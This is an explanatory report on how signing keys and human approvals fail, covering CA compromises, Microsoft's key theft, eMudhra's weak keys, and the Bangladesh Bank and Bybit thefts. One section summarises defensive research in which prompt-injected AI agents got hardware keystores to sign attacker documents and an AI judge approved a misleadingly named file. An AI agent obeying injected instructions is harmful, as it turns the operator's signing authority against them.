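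The intruder had tampered with the logs, which were on the same servers, so nobody could draw up a complete list of the false certificates to revoke. Browser makers instead withdrew trust from DigiNotar as a whole. Microsoft delayed its block in the Netherlands for about a week at the Dutch government's request, because the government's own sites depended on DigiNotar and needed time to switch. The government took over the company's operations, and the company went bankrupt on 20 September 2011.

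### Certificate Transparency

Until then, a CA could sign a certificate for Google without anyone at Google knowing. Three Google engineers, Laurie, Langley and Käsper, set out a remedy in *Certificate Transparency* (2013). It works like this:

1. Before a CA issues a certificate, it submits the details to public logs that several organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to list the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
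3. The website presents the timestamps along with its certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate that lacks them.
4. Owners of websites, or services they pay, search the logs for certificates in their names.

The log operator regularly publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of everything in the log. If the operator later deleted or altered an entry, the new fingerprint would not be consistent with the old ones, and anyone who had kept the old ones could prove that the log had been changed.

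Logging makes misuse visible but does not prevent it. Someone with a CA's signing key can log a false certificate and use it at once, and it will work until a person notices the entry and gets browsers to block it. A domain owner who never checks the logs will not see the false certificate there. The protection also covers only programs that require timestamps from the logs. Chrome has required them for new certificates since 2018 and desktop Firefox only since 2025, while much software other than browsers still does not.

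### Microsoft, 2023

When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, Microsoft's identity system signs a token, a short statement of who the person is. Mail servers and other services accept any token with a valid signature, so whoever holds the signing key can log in as anyone. No public log lists these tokens.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated the theft of a Microsoft signing key in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in March 2021. Organisations rotate their keys, meaning they replace them at intervals, so that a secretly copied key will eventually stop working. Microsoft had automated rotation for business accounts but still did it by hand for consumer accounts. After manual rotation caused a major outage in 2021, it stopped rotating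 the consumer keys. It also had no alarm to alert staff that an old key was still in use. Stopping rotation avoided more outages of this kind but increased the risk from stolen keys, and the 2016 key still worked two years later.

A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that the Board linked to the Chinese state, used the key in May and June 2023. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but Microsoft's business email service did not check which kind of account a key was for, so the group could also read government mail. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

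State Department analysts, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion on 15 June, through their own alert for unusual mailbox access, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence, so a victim on a cheaper plan would have had little chance of seeing the intrusion.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft's leading theory, published in September 2023, was that a system crash in April 2021 had saved the key in a snapshot of the system's memory, and that the group found the snapshot after staff moved it to a less protected network. In March 2024 Microsoft added a correction saying it had never found a snapshot that contained the key. The Board criticised the company for letting the earlier account stand for months. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider copying the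 key at its creation and an adversary using a quantum computer.

The list was so long because copying a key leaves the original in place, so an inventory would have found nothing missing. The theft could have happened at any time from 2016 on. The Board called the intrusion "preventable" and blamed Microsoft's security culture. Microsoft has since moved these signing keys into HSMs that rotate them automatically, and has made the detailed logs available to customers on standard plans.

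### eMudhra, 2026

DigiNotar's and Microsoft's keys were well made, but in October 2026 browser makers learned that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had been using some keys that gave no protection.

To get a public key of the kind eMudhra used, software multiplies a fixed point on a mathematical curve by the private key. On eMudhra's curve, the standard P-384, the private key can have up to 116 digits. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public key, provided the private key was picked at random from the whole range. eMudhra's eight private keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Tsai, 2026). Someone who tried the whole numbers in order from 1 would have found all eight by the 237th attempt. Strong private keys have hundreds of bits of randomness, as *Weak encryption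 certificates could have let hackers easily spoof websites* (Geller, 2026) explained, and these had between three and eight.

The keys belonged to intermediate CAs. A CA normally locks away its most important key, the root key, and uses it only to certify intermediate keys, which do the everyday signing. eMudhra created 24 intermediate CAs in a key generation ceremony on 30 April 2025. Eight of them got weak keys, six for website certificates and two for signing software, according to *Compromised eMudhra intermediate certificates* (2026) by Talos, Cisco's security research arm.

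A key ceremony is a scripted meeting at which staff create or use an important key while witnesses check each step against the script. eMudhra held one, and used HSMs certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, a US government standard that covers tamper resistance and random number generation. eMudhra (2026) stressed this in its public statement after people suggested that it had used no HSMs.

The trouble came from a change to the usual script. Some customers wanted their certificates issued from data centres in the United States or Europe, so eMudhra had to be able to move the keys there. This involves wrapping a key (encrypting it for transport) and unwrapping it on arrival. Staff rehearsed this during the ceremony, with approval. *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes eMudhra's explanation to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The HSM first generated strong keys, but the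 rehearsal left a second, weak set beside them under similar labels, and staff picked the weak set by mistake when they prepared the certificates. eMudhra signed those certificates with its root key. Sectigo, another CA, received the same keys for cross-signing, which lets a certificate also lead back to a second company's root.

In a later answer to Google, also quoted by Hochstein, eMudhra said the two sets had the same labels, and the participants had known both existed but had not realised they contained different data. It described the weak keys as "re-imported objects". If that is right, they never came from the HSM's certified random number generator, because an imported key already contains its number. The change from a 116-digit number to 4 was still unexplained. eMudhra said it had not confirmed the root cause, and hired the accounting firm KPMG to review the incident. The main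 incident record, Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), was still open on 10 November.

Hochstein, who writes about software failures, pointed out that the customers had asked for local data centres to improve their security, and that the step that went wrong was a test.

### Why nobody noticed for 18 months

The keys passed two rounds of independent audits. eMudhra has promised to explain why its controls missed them, but the limits of each check are part of the explanation. FIPS certification covers the device, not the scripts a customer runs on it. Auditors check whether a company has sound procedures and follows them, and here the company had approved the departure from its procedure. Witnesses at a ceremony can see the commands and labels but not the private key, which the HSM is designed to hide. One of Anderson's banks gave every customer the same PIN and failed to notice for much the same reason.

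Anyone could examine the public keys, but they looked normal. A public key made from the number 4 is as long as any other and passes the standard validity test, which checks that it is a proper point on the curve. To catch the fault, someone had to think of comparing the public key from before the rehearsal with the one from after it, or of testing for very small private keys. Either check takes a computer less than a second.

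Oversight did catch smaller lapses. According to Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2025), eMudhra entered a CA certificate from 30 April 2025 in the industry's public database two days late and filed an incident report about it.

A much better clue came a month after the ceremony, on 29 May 2025, when eMudhra published lists of revoked certificates for six of its new CAs and the signatures on the lists failed to verify. Sectigo emailed a warning on 3 June, but eMudhra's mail filter quarantined it, so Sectigo wrote again on 5 June. In a separate record, Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2025), the company blamed the failure on staff using the wrong key in a manual process. It published corrected lists the next morning and added automatic checks of every signature. Mozilla closed the case in July.

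Those six CAs have the same names as the six website CAs whose keys were weak. A revocation list verifies only against the public key in the CA's certificate, and the certificates already contained the weak keys, so eMudhra must have signed the corrected lists with those keys. The faulty lists may well have been signed with the strong original keys. If so, eMudhra's staff replaced good signatures with worthless ones because only those passed the test. This is an inference, although Mozilla's main record does list the earlier case as related. The new automatic checks could not have helped, since a signature made with the key 4 is valid.

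### Discovery and clean-up

A security researcher known as Wayne reported the keys to Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla at the same time on 17 October 2026. According to eMudhra, he reportedly used AI-assisted tools. He proved that he could use all eight keys by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each one. The disclosure website, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), published the signatures for anyone to check.

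Mozilla acted in less than three hours, according to the times in its notice to the security community (Jackson, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*). Chrome's block took effect without an update or restart, and it covered the keys themselves rather than individual certificates (Google, *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates*, 2026). The cross-signed certificates therefore stopped working too.

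| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 17 October, 20:06 UTC | Mozilla receives the report |
| 17 October, 22:59 UTC | Mozilla finishes blocking the certificates in Firefox |
| 17 October | Google blocks the keys in Chrome |
| 18 October | eMudhra revokes the eight certificates |
| 19 October | Apple starts blocking them on its devices; makers of other software receive a warning |
| 20 October | Microsoft's block is in place; Mozilla removes the root above the weak keys from the list it supplies to other software |
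| 23 October | Apple blocks that root |
| 16 November | Announced cut-off after which Chrome and Firefox reject new certificates from eMudhra's other main root |
| 30 November | Announced date for Apple to drop that other root entirely |

The clean-up was slower outside the browsers. Many programs carry their own list of trusted roots and don't check whether a certificate has been revoked, so each needed its own update. The disclosure website listed more than 20 such programs, including several versions of Linux and the standard tools for the programming languages Go, Python and Rust. Talos expected that virtual private networks would need updates too. On Macs, command-line tools such as curl and git did not apply Apple's block, and Tsai reported that Apple was still promising a fix in a future version of macOS at the end of October. Filippo Valsorda, who helps maintain Go's cryptography,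 told Ars Technica that the job would be "bigger than Heartbleed", the 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library. He expected forgotten Linux machines and small connected devices to stay exposed for a long time.

Certificate Transparency logs provide some evidence about the previous 18 months. They contained no certificate from any of the eight CAs. Browsers that require timestamps would have rejected an unlogged certificate, so attackers could not have fooled users of those browsers. There is no such evidence either way for other software, and someone who used the key against an office's VPN would have left no trace in the logs. Talos had seen no malicious use by 21 October, and eMudhra said it knew of none.

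Most of the harm came from the response, because withdrawing the root also cut off certificates that had nothing wrong with them. eMudhra said that about 30,800 of these belonged to one group of American customers and that only that group was affected. But Mozilla's main record also links to reports from users who could not load two Indian government sites. eMudhra (2026) announced on 22 October that it would leave the website certificate business.

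Google was not satisfied with that. In the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026), it said that eMudhra had not convincingly ruled out further risk when asked how it handled keys, so Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from the other root as well. The problem then spread to eight more CAs, which were also revoked, and Microsoft withdrew its trust, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*.

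### A jammed safe

People often respond to cases like these by making custody stricter. The signing key for the root of the internet's naming system has about the strictest custody of any key in civilian use. It authenticates the records that turn names such as example.org into network addresses. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, keeps the key in HSMs at two guarded sites in the United States. About four times a year, it holds a ceremony, broadcast live, to sign the working keys for the coming quarter. At least three of a site's seven crypto officers, trusted volunteers from around the world, must attend. Each has a key to a deposit box that holds a smart card for the HSM, and the boxes are inside a safe that only ICANN's staff can open.

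On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, staff found that the lock on one of the safes had failed. The officers had already travelled there. ICANN postponed the ceremony, a locksmith drilled the safe open, and the signing went ahead on 16 February. The four-day delay did not affect internet users, because the ceremony had been scheduled seven weeks before the signatures were needed in April.

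Two months later the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. Some of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN, and a small number of its staff went ahead and signed enough for nine months instead of three. This kept the system running, but ICANN's employees temporarily held items that the rules normally keep from them, and the signatures would stay valid for three times as long. Both decisions were reasonable in April 2020, but they show how strict custody rules get loosened in an emergency. Microsoft also gave up some security to keep its service running, though less carefully, when it stopped rotating its keys after an outage.

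### What this means for an authoriser of AI chips

The body that signs licences for AI chips would have a harder job than ICANN because it would have to sign far more often. Petrie's example of a million chips works out at 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 every second. Officials could not meet in person to sign each one. A quorum could approve a list of chips, but a computer would have to do the signing with a key that was active all day, as some of DigiNotar's were. An intruder who could send requests to that computer would get valid licences without stealing the key.

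CAs limit this danger by keeping the root key offline and using replaceable intermediate keys for daily signing. A chip could use the same arrangement if each block checked two signatures, the root key's on the intermediate key and the intermediate key's on the licence. This would need more circuitry than Petrie's basic block. The chip would also need a way to detect that an intermediate key was no longer valid. The simplest way is to make every intermediate key expire after a short time, but each block would then need a clock or counter that its owner could not manipulate.

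If a thief copied the key anyway, the authoriser's records would show nothing wrong. Its staff might notice only that some chips had stopped asking for licences, which also happens when chips break, lose power or go into storage. A browser detected the DigiNotar fraud, and a customer who kept good logs detected the Microsoft one. The victims in both cases wanted the fraud to stop, but the owner of an illicitly licensed chip benefits from it and has good reason to keep quiet. The theft might therefore stay hidden until an inspection or an informer revealed it.

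A block might refuse any licence that lacked a signed timestamp from an independent public log. A thief would then have to either publish the forged licences or steal the log's key too. The block could check the timestamp without a network connection. To catch forgeries, somebody would still have to compare the log, which would grow by billions of entries a day, with what the authoriser had meant to approve.

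Recovering from a stolen signing key would be much harder than on the web. Mozilla could block eMudhra's keys in three hours because browsers regularly fetch new instructions. Petrie's blocks cannot take a new public key, so a stolen signing key would keep working for as long as the chips in its batch did. A FlexHEG device could get a new key through a firmware update, unless the thief also controlled the updates.

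An authoriser that lost every copy of its signing key would find out by the next round of licences, because it would be unable to sign them. Losing only a backup is easier to miss. An authoriser that had never practised restoring its key might learn only after a fire that its backups were useless. Rehearsals are therefore necessary, but they carry a risk of their own, since eMudhra's weak keys came out of a rehearsal.

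Petrie's list of risks includes theft and deletion but not a key that was weak from the start. A weak key would be the hardest of the three to notice, because licences would still verify, chips would still run and stop on schedule, and auditors would still find a certified HSM and a signed ceremony script. Batch keys would limit the damage only if different people made them with different software. eMudhra's eight keys were all different, but all were bad because the same faulty script had handled them.

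eMudhra's certificates were public, so an outsider could test them, and it still took until the 535th day. An authoriser that kept its public keys confidential would lose even that chance, and gain little, since anyone with a chip and a good microscope could read the key from the wiring. It would do better to publish each key and invite people to attack it for some months before a factory builds it into a million chips.

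## What happens when authorised people approve the wrong thing?

Even when a key is strong and kept safe, its holder can still sign a mistake, because the signing calculation works the same way whether or not they have read the message. The message is a string of bytes that few people could read, so key-holders approve a description that a program shows on screen. If the description is false, the signature on the real message is still valid.

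Thieves have used such misunderstandings to take very large sums from institutions whose cryptography worked. In the Bangladesh Bank theft of 2016, another bank approved payments because it assumed that a valid order was a genuine one. At the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, the company's own executives unknowingly approved the theft.

### Bangladesh Bank, 2016

Many central banks keep dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and send it payment orders through the SWIFT network. In early 2016, someone obtained a SWIFT operator's login at Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and installed malware on its systems. Reuters reporters Das and Spicer reconstructed the theft from interviews, payment messages and other documents. According to a Bangladeshi police forensics chief, the bank had no firewall and had connected its SWIFT computers with second-hand $10 switches.

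The thieves began sending orders on the evening of Thursday 4 February in Dhaka, as the weekend was starting. Over about four hours they sent 35, totalling $951 million. The New York Fed rejected them all because they did not name the correspondent banks that would pass the money on. The thieves corrected the format and resent them. This time five went through automatically, and the Fed paid out $101 million.

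The corrected orders were valid but very unusual for Bangladesh Bank. It had sent 285 orders in the previous eight months, or about 36 a month, and none had paid an individual. This time a month's worth arrived in four hours, and most were payable to individuals. The Fed's staff mainly checked formatting, authentication and compliance with American sanctions and money-laundering rules. They also looked for unusual patterns, but usually not until the day after the request.

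A coincidence prevented a much larger loss. Much of the money was to go to a Philippine bank whose address contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. The match made the Fed look more closely, and it did not pay the remaining 30 orders, worth about $850 million. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case called this a "total fluke". Of the five orders the Fed did pay, one contained a spelling error that led to the return of $20 million. The other four also contained the word "Jupiter", but the Fed had paid them before anyone looked more closely. Their $81 million went to the Philippines, where most of it disappeared into casinos. A source quoted by Fortune (2016) complained that the Fed could "give no answer" why it had paid five orders and stopped 30.

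The Fed sent questions to Dhaka, starting on Thursday with a query about 12 of the orders, but the malware blocked them and disabled the printer that normally printed SWIFT acknowledgements. The official on duty on Friday took this for an ordinary fault, because the printer had failed before. Staff did not manage to print the messages until about 12:30 on Saturday, roughly 40 hours after the first order. They then tried to stop the payments by email, telephone and fax, but the Fed monitored those addresses and numbers only on weekdays. On Tuesday morning, Dhaka time, the Fed finally told Bangladesh Bank that it had alerted the other banks.

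The New York Fed's *Statement on Media Reports About Bangladesh* (2016) stressed that SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the orders. That was true, but authentication showed only that the orders came from Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT account, which the thieves were using. According to The Star (2016), the Fed's security managers had worried in earlier years that criminals might take over a foreign central bank's computers, but they judged it unlikely.

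SWIFT responded by setting security rules for its customers. That September, Swift (2016) announced that every customer would have to declare each year whether it met 16 mandatory controls. From January 2018, SWIFT would show each customer's status to the banks it dealt with and report customers that fell short to their regulators. The 2026 version of the rules has 26 mandatory controls and 6 advisory ones, according to Deloitte, and a bank now needs an independent assessment to support its declaration.

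The controls include separating SWIFT systems from the rest of a bank's network, protecting staff credentials and detecting unusual activity, according to Swift's *Understand Controls*. They deal mainly with what went wrong in Dhaka. The programme's head, Pat Antonacci, defended that emphasis in American Banker's *Swift works to get more presence in banks' security plans*, saying SWIFT saw the greatest risk in members' own systems. But better protection at the sending bank does not make the receiving bank question a valid order that makes no sense. SWIFT had also promised tools to flag payments that departed from a customer's normal pattern, according to Reuters' *NY Fed and Bangladesh's Central Bank Are Scaling Back Cybersecurity Measures* (2016).

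### Bybit, 2025

The Dubai-based exchange Bybit kept ether, the Ethereum network's currency, in a cold wallet, whose signing keys stay offline. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to sign each transfer out of it, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. On 21 February 2025 they approved what looked like a routine transfer to a hot wallet, which stays online. Half an hour later the chief financial officer called Zhou to say that all the ether was gone.

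The executives had unknowingly signed away control of the wallet. The wallet was a smart contract, a program on the Ethereum network that holds money and enforces rules about who can move it. The screen had shown the correct address, according to a company post quoted in Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025). Bybit (2025) said the attackers had "altered the smart contract logic and masked the signing interface". They took more than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth over $1.5 billion.

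The false screen came from a supplier's product, Safe{Wallet}, a free program that Bybit and other companies used to prepare transfers. A week after the theft, the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published the Safe{Wallet} team's finding that the attackers had compromised a developer's computer and used it to propose a disguised transaction. Outside reviewers found no flaw in Safe's smart contracts or source code. Bybit announced that two forensic firms it had hired found no sign of a break-in at the exchange itself. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korean state hackers. The executives' signatures were genuine and given in good faith, and none of these accounts involves a stolen signing key or a broken cipher.

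The signers could also have checked details of the transaction on the hardware wallet they signed with, a small device that stores a key and can show details of what it is about to sign. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis said they had approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device, which is known as blind signing. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that people sign blind for convenience, or because the interface cannot show them everything. It is therefore unclear how much a more careful signer would have understood. Safe called the difficulty of verifying transactions an "ecosystem-wide challenge" and promised to lead work on it.

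Bybit had at least one earlier warning about its supplier, Safe. It kept using Safe's software although it knew the software was incompatible with another of its security services, according to CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*. Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals. Oded Vanunu of the security firm Check Point told Communications of the ACM that such systems look for odd patterns, so a transaction obtained by deceiving insiders may look normal. Zhou said afterwards, "I should have paid more attention on this area."

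Bybit borrowed from other firms and drew on its reserves to pay customers who wanted their money back. When Communications of the ACM reported on the case, investigators had recovered or frozen about $40 million, less than 3% of the loss. Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) lists more than 50 reforms. The company adopted HSMs and multi-party computation, which splits the work of signing among several devices so that none holds the whole key. These protect keys from theft, but nobody had stolen Bybit's keys. Security experts now also supervise every authorisation from start to finish, which is more relevant but will help only if they look at something other than the signers' screen.

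### What a quorum is worth

Bybit required several signatures so that one person's mistake could not empty the wallet. The more independent the signers' mistakes are, the more protection this gives.

Take a three-of-five quorum that receives a false request. Suppose each approver has a 5% chance of falling for it, independently of the others. The request succeeds if three, four or all five approve it:

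10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116, or about 0.12%.

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three people out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. With these figures, about one false request in 860 gets through.

Now suppose that all five approvers rely on one display, which is wrong 5% of the time, and approve whatever looks right on it. One false request in 20 gets through, 43 times as many as when the approvers err independently at the same rate. Requiring all five to approve wouldn't help, because they would all see the same wrong information.

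Most organisations fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose the shared display is wrong 1% of the time, and each approver has an independent 5% chance of error when it is right. The quorum then fails with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116, or about 1.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the display, so requiring all five approvals would only reduce it to 1.0%.

The percentages are invented, and treating the display's errors as random is optimistic because an attacker chooses when the display is wrong. The attackers designed the false Safe screen specifically for Bybit. A display can therefore be accurate for years and then fail on the transaction an attacker targets.

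A quorum can also fail because its members cannot assemble. If each of the five is unreachable 5% of the time, independently, a three-of-five quorum is stuck whenever three or more are missing. The sum is the same as before, so the answer is again 0.12%. If everyone depends on one network that is down 5% of the time, it is 5%. The two sums match only because three is both the number of approvals needed and the number of absences that blocks them. Other thresholds reduce one risk and raise the other:

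| Approvals needed | Chance of approving a false request | Chance that the quorum cannot assemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Any of these, if everyone depends on one display or one network | 5% | 5% |

In an emergency, each key-holder's chance of being absent is probably higher than 5%. If it is 30% at four in the morning on a public holiday, a three-of-five quorum will fail to assemble 16% of the time. Absences also tend to coincide, as they did at Bangladesh Bank, where most of the staff were off for the same weekend.

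### Protected keys and confused deputies

Software can also approve the wrong thing. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, increasingly sign code changes and documents for their operators. If the signing key is stored in an ordinary file, an attacker may be able to trick the agent into revealing it. Keeping the key in a hardware keystore, such as a hardware security module (HSM), prevents this.

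*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) shows that the keystore does not solve the problem of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or document that the agent will read. If the agent follows the instruction, it requests a signature from the keystore in the usual way. The keystore signs because it cannot distinguish this request from one the operator wanted. Computer scientists call this the confused-deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

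The researchers, who work at Huawei's hardware security laboratory in Helsinki, ran 12 attack scenarios four times on each of three AI models. Without their defences, 18.1% of the 144 attacks succeeded. That figure combines 36 attempts to read a key from an ordinary file with 108 attempts to obtain a signature from a keystore that protected the key. Of those 108 attempts, 18 (about 17%) succeeded, although the key never left the keystore. The keystore was a software imitation. The researchers checked that their system worked with a real security chip but did not repeat the attacks on it. This probably matters little, since the attacks act on the agent, not the chip.

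Their main defence is to have the operator record a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact document to be signed, before the agent reads anything. Software between the agent and the keystore then refuses any document with a different fingerprint. With all the defences in place, none of the 144 attacks succeeded, and the agents completed all 20 of the legitimate tasks they attempted. The result for substituted documents follows from the design, because a different document has a different fingerprint.

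Often the operator cannot know the document in advance, for instance when asking an agent to fix a fault in a program and then sign the fix. For these cases the researchers tried a second AI model as a judge. It compared each request with the operator's instruction, but it saw only the file's name and size, not its contents. When the operator had asked for a signature on "contract.txt", the judge rejected all 60 attempts to substitute a file called "appendix_b.txt". But it approved a file called "contract_v2_final_approved.txt" in all 60 trials.

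Sambrook and Sovio therefore do not rely on the judge. If the operator has not committed to a document, their system asks a human. The less an operator can specify beforehand, the more security depends on somebody's judgement at the time. They acknowledge that people who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading, and their prototype does not limit the number. Their attack tests did not measure human judgement, because nobody answered the requests and the system treated silence as refusal. The tests show that a planted request has to wait for a person, but not that the person will spot it, which Bybit's executives failed to do.

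Committing in advance would be difficult with Petrie's chip, because nobody can know a nonce before the chip generates it. Authorisers would also sign every licence without knowing what they were approving, since they can learn nothing from a nonce. An authoriser could instead commit to a list of approved chips and the amount of use allowed to each, but each request would also need proof of which chip it came from. Stop orders are easier to check because they are short and people can read them. Officials could agree on the exact wording of an order long before they needed it.

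### Independent checks and what they cost in an emergency

An independent display gives approvers a second description of the message, on a separate machine with software from a different supplier. If two displays are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time. After the Bangladesh theft, SWIFT introduced a similar check, a daily report of each bank's message traffic, according to American Banker's *Swift Announces Further Anti-Fraud Measures*. Bangladesh Bank already had a printed record, but it came from the infected system. A daily report can arrive too late to stop a payment, though it may still help recover the money.

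In an emergency, approvers may not have the second display with them. If they have it and the two displays don't match, they must choose between signing something they cannot verify and refusing an order that may be urgent. An authority should decide in advance which to do. It should also treat a missing record as a warning, which Bangladesh Bank's staff did not do when their printer stopped working.

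A delay between approval and effect gives people time to cancel an order, but it helps only if someone uses that time to check. Bybit learned of the theft because the money had gone, so if the transfer had waited an hour, staff might have found out an hour later, unless someone had examined the pending transaction on another system. With AI controls, a one-day delay on stop orders would let a dangerous system run for another day. An authority could delay only orders that loosen a control, such as new firmware with weaker rules, and let stop orders take effect at once. But a deceived quorum could then still shut down a hospital's computers immediately.

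Limits reduce the damage from a wrong approval. Bybit's other cold wallets were unaffected, so the thieves took about $1.5 billion from a company that held more than $20 billion. Petrie's different keys for different batches of chips would similarly contain a loss. Sambrook and Sovio limited each agent session to 15 signatures and five minutes. A limit works only if the approval it restricts cannot also change it. The attackers changed the logic of Bybit's smart contract, so a spending cap written into that contract might not have survived.

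A cap on licences set a little above normal traffic would restrict what an intruder could obtain, but it would also hold up legitimate users when their demand is unusually high. For example, a data centre restarting after a power cut would be delayed because every chip needs new licences at the same time. Somebody would need the power to lift the cap, and an intruder would then try to deceive that person.

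A call-back confirms an order through a different channel, usually a telephone call to a known number. According to Gulf Times' *Fed had major lapse in robbery*, Bangladesh Bank and the New York Fed agreed on a "multi-tiered payment authentication system" on 15 February 2016. It required the Fed to telephone one of two or three Bangladeshi officials whose voice samples it held before paying. Criminals can also deceive people by telephone, as they do with company help desks, but a stolen SWIFT login alone would no longer have been enough to obtain a payment.

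Call-backs also need someone to answer the phone at any hour. Bangladesh Bank had no 24-hour hotline to call that Saturday. The Fed has since set one up for its roughly 250 foreign account holders, a source told Das and Spicer.

By August 2016 the two banks had agreed to withdraw the extra telephone checks. Sources told Reuters that the Fed wanted this because the calls delayed genuine payments. A senior official at Bangladesh Bank wanted more time to improve its systems first. As with the British banks in Anderson's survey, the institution that wanted less checking had not lost the money.

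## How are staff deceived into giving access away?

A call-back works only if the person making the call can tell who has answered. Company help desks have the same problem identifying people every day, when employees who have lost phones or forgotten passwords call to regain access. Help-desk staff can reset even a strong login for anyone they believe, which makes them a common target of social engineering, the practice of gaining access by deceiving, pressuring or bribing people.

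### Why recovery is weaker than login

An employee might log in with a security key, a small device that holds a signing key and signs a fresh random number from the website each time. An intruder can't get past it by guessing. But if the employee loses the device, the company has to let them in on weaker evidence, such as an email account, a date of birth or a familiar voice. An intruder can attack either the login or this recovery process. If an attempt succeeds once in 10,000 times on the login and once in 50 on the recovery process, making the login ten times stronger hardly changes the intruder's chances.

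NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set the rules for logging in to US government services online. They let users recover an account with a code they saved earlier, with a code sent to an address on file or to a trusted contact, or by repeating the original identity check. A saved code must contain at least 64 random bits, which allows about 18 billion billion possibilities. A code sent by text message or email needs only six digits, which allows a million, so NIST limits the number of guesses and how long the code lasts. Those limits don't stop someone who has taken over the email account. An organisation may also add its own recovery method, such as a conversation with a support agent, if it analyses the risk first.

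Organisations cannot abolish account recovery, because if the holders of a stop-order key could never replace a lost login, a few misplaced devices would leave nobody able to halt the system. NIST tries to make recovery rare and visible. It encourages people to register at least two separate means of login and requires a notice to the user after every recovery, so that the real owner can object. It also accepts that recovery may involve long waits. Emergency access is harder to protect this way because its purpose is to avoid waiting.

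### Two casino companies and a retailer

In the late summer of 2023, intruders got into two of the largest casino companies in the United States. One of them, Caesars Entertainment, blamed "a social engineering attack on an outsourced IT support vendor" in its *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to investors. The intruders gained access on 18 August and began copying data around 23 August, according to the company's report to the Maine Attorney General. Caesars noticed suspicious activity on 19 August, according to the *Notice of Data Security Incident* it sent to Maryland's attorney general, but did not prevent the theft. The intruders took the loyalty-programme database, which held driving licence and social security numbers.

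Caesars said it had taken steps to make sure the thieves deleted the data but could not guarantee that they had. It also said it had strengthened its own systems and made sure the vendor took corrective measures. SiliconANGLE (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Caesars had paid about half of a $30 million demand.

Its casinos stayed open throughout. At MGM Resorts, by contrast, many hotel services shut down after an intrusion that press reports traced to a telephone call to the help desk. MGM expected to lose $100 million in profit and had spent less than $10 million on consultants and lawyers, according to Palmeri (2023). S&P Global (2023) put the lost profit at about a tenth of MGM's operating earnings in the same quarter of 2022.

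The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) lost more after an attacker got into its systems on 17 April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the attacker had impersonated a particular person, using that person's details, and that the route in involved a third party. "They didn't just rock up and say 'Would you change my password?'", Norman said. M&S already used two-factor login and had trebled its cyber-security staff to 80 over two or three years. But 50,000 people worked on its systems, and an attacker needed to deceive only one of them.

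M&S noticed the intruders after two days and shut down many of its own systems to contain them. It took no online orders for more than six weeks, according to TheIndustry.fashion's *M&S cyber attackers may have worked with Asia-based DragonForce, MPs hear* (2025). The company estimated its lost profit at £300 million and hoped to recover up to half of that through insurance and other savings. Norman said each week without online sales cost about £10 million, so those weeks account for roughly a fifth of the total. The rest came from wider disruption and a slow recovery. At first, M&S let people work on the restored systems only from inside a data centre. Its general counsel advised other companies to make sure they could run on pen and paper.

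In July 2025, the FBI and allied agencies updated an advisory that described the same approach as a continuing threat. Members of Scattered Spider, a loose criminal group that press reports linked to all three companies, were posing as employees to get help desks to reset passwords and move logins to new devices.

### Coinbase's support agents

Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) says that criminals bribed a group of overseas support agents at Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, to copy customers' details from the systems they used at work. The agents handed over no passwords, private keys or funds. The criminals used the details to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to send them money. They also demanded $20 million from the company, which refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

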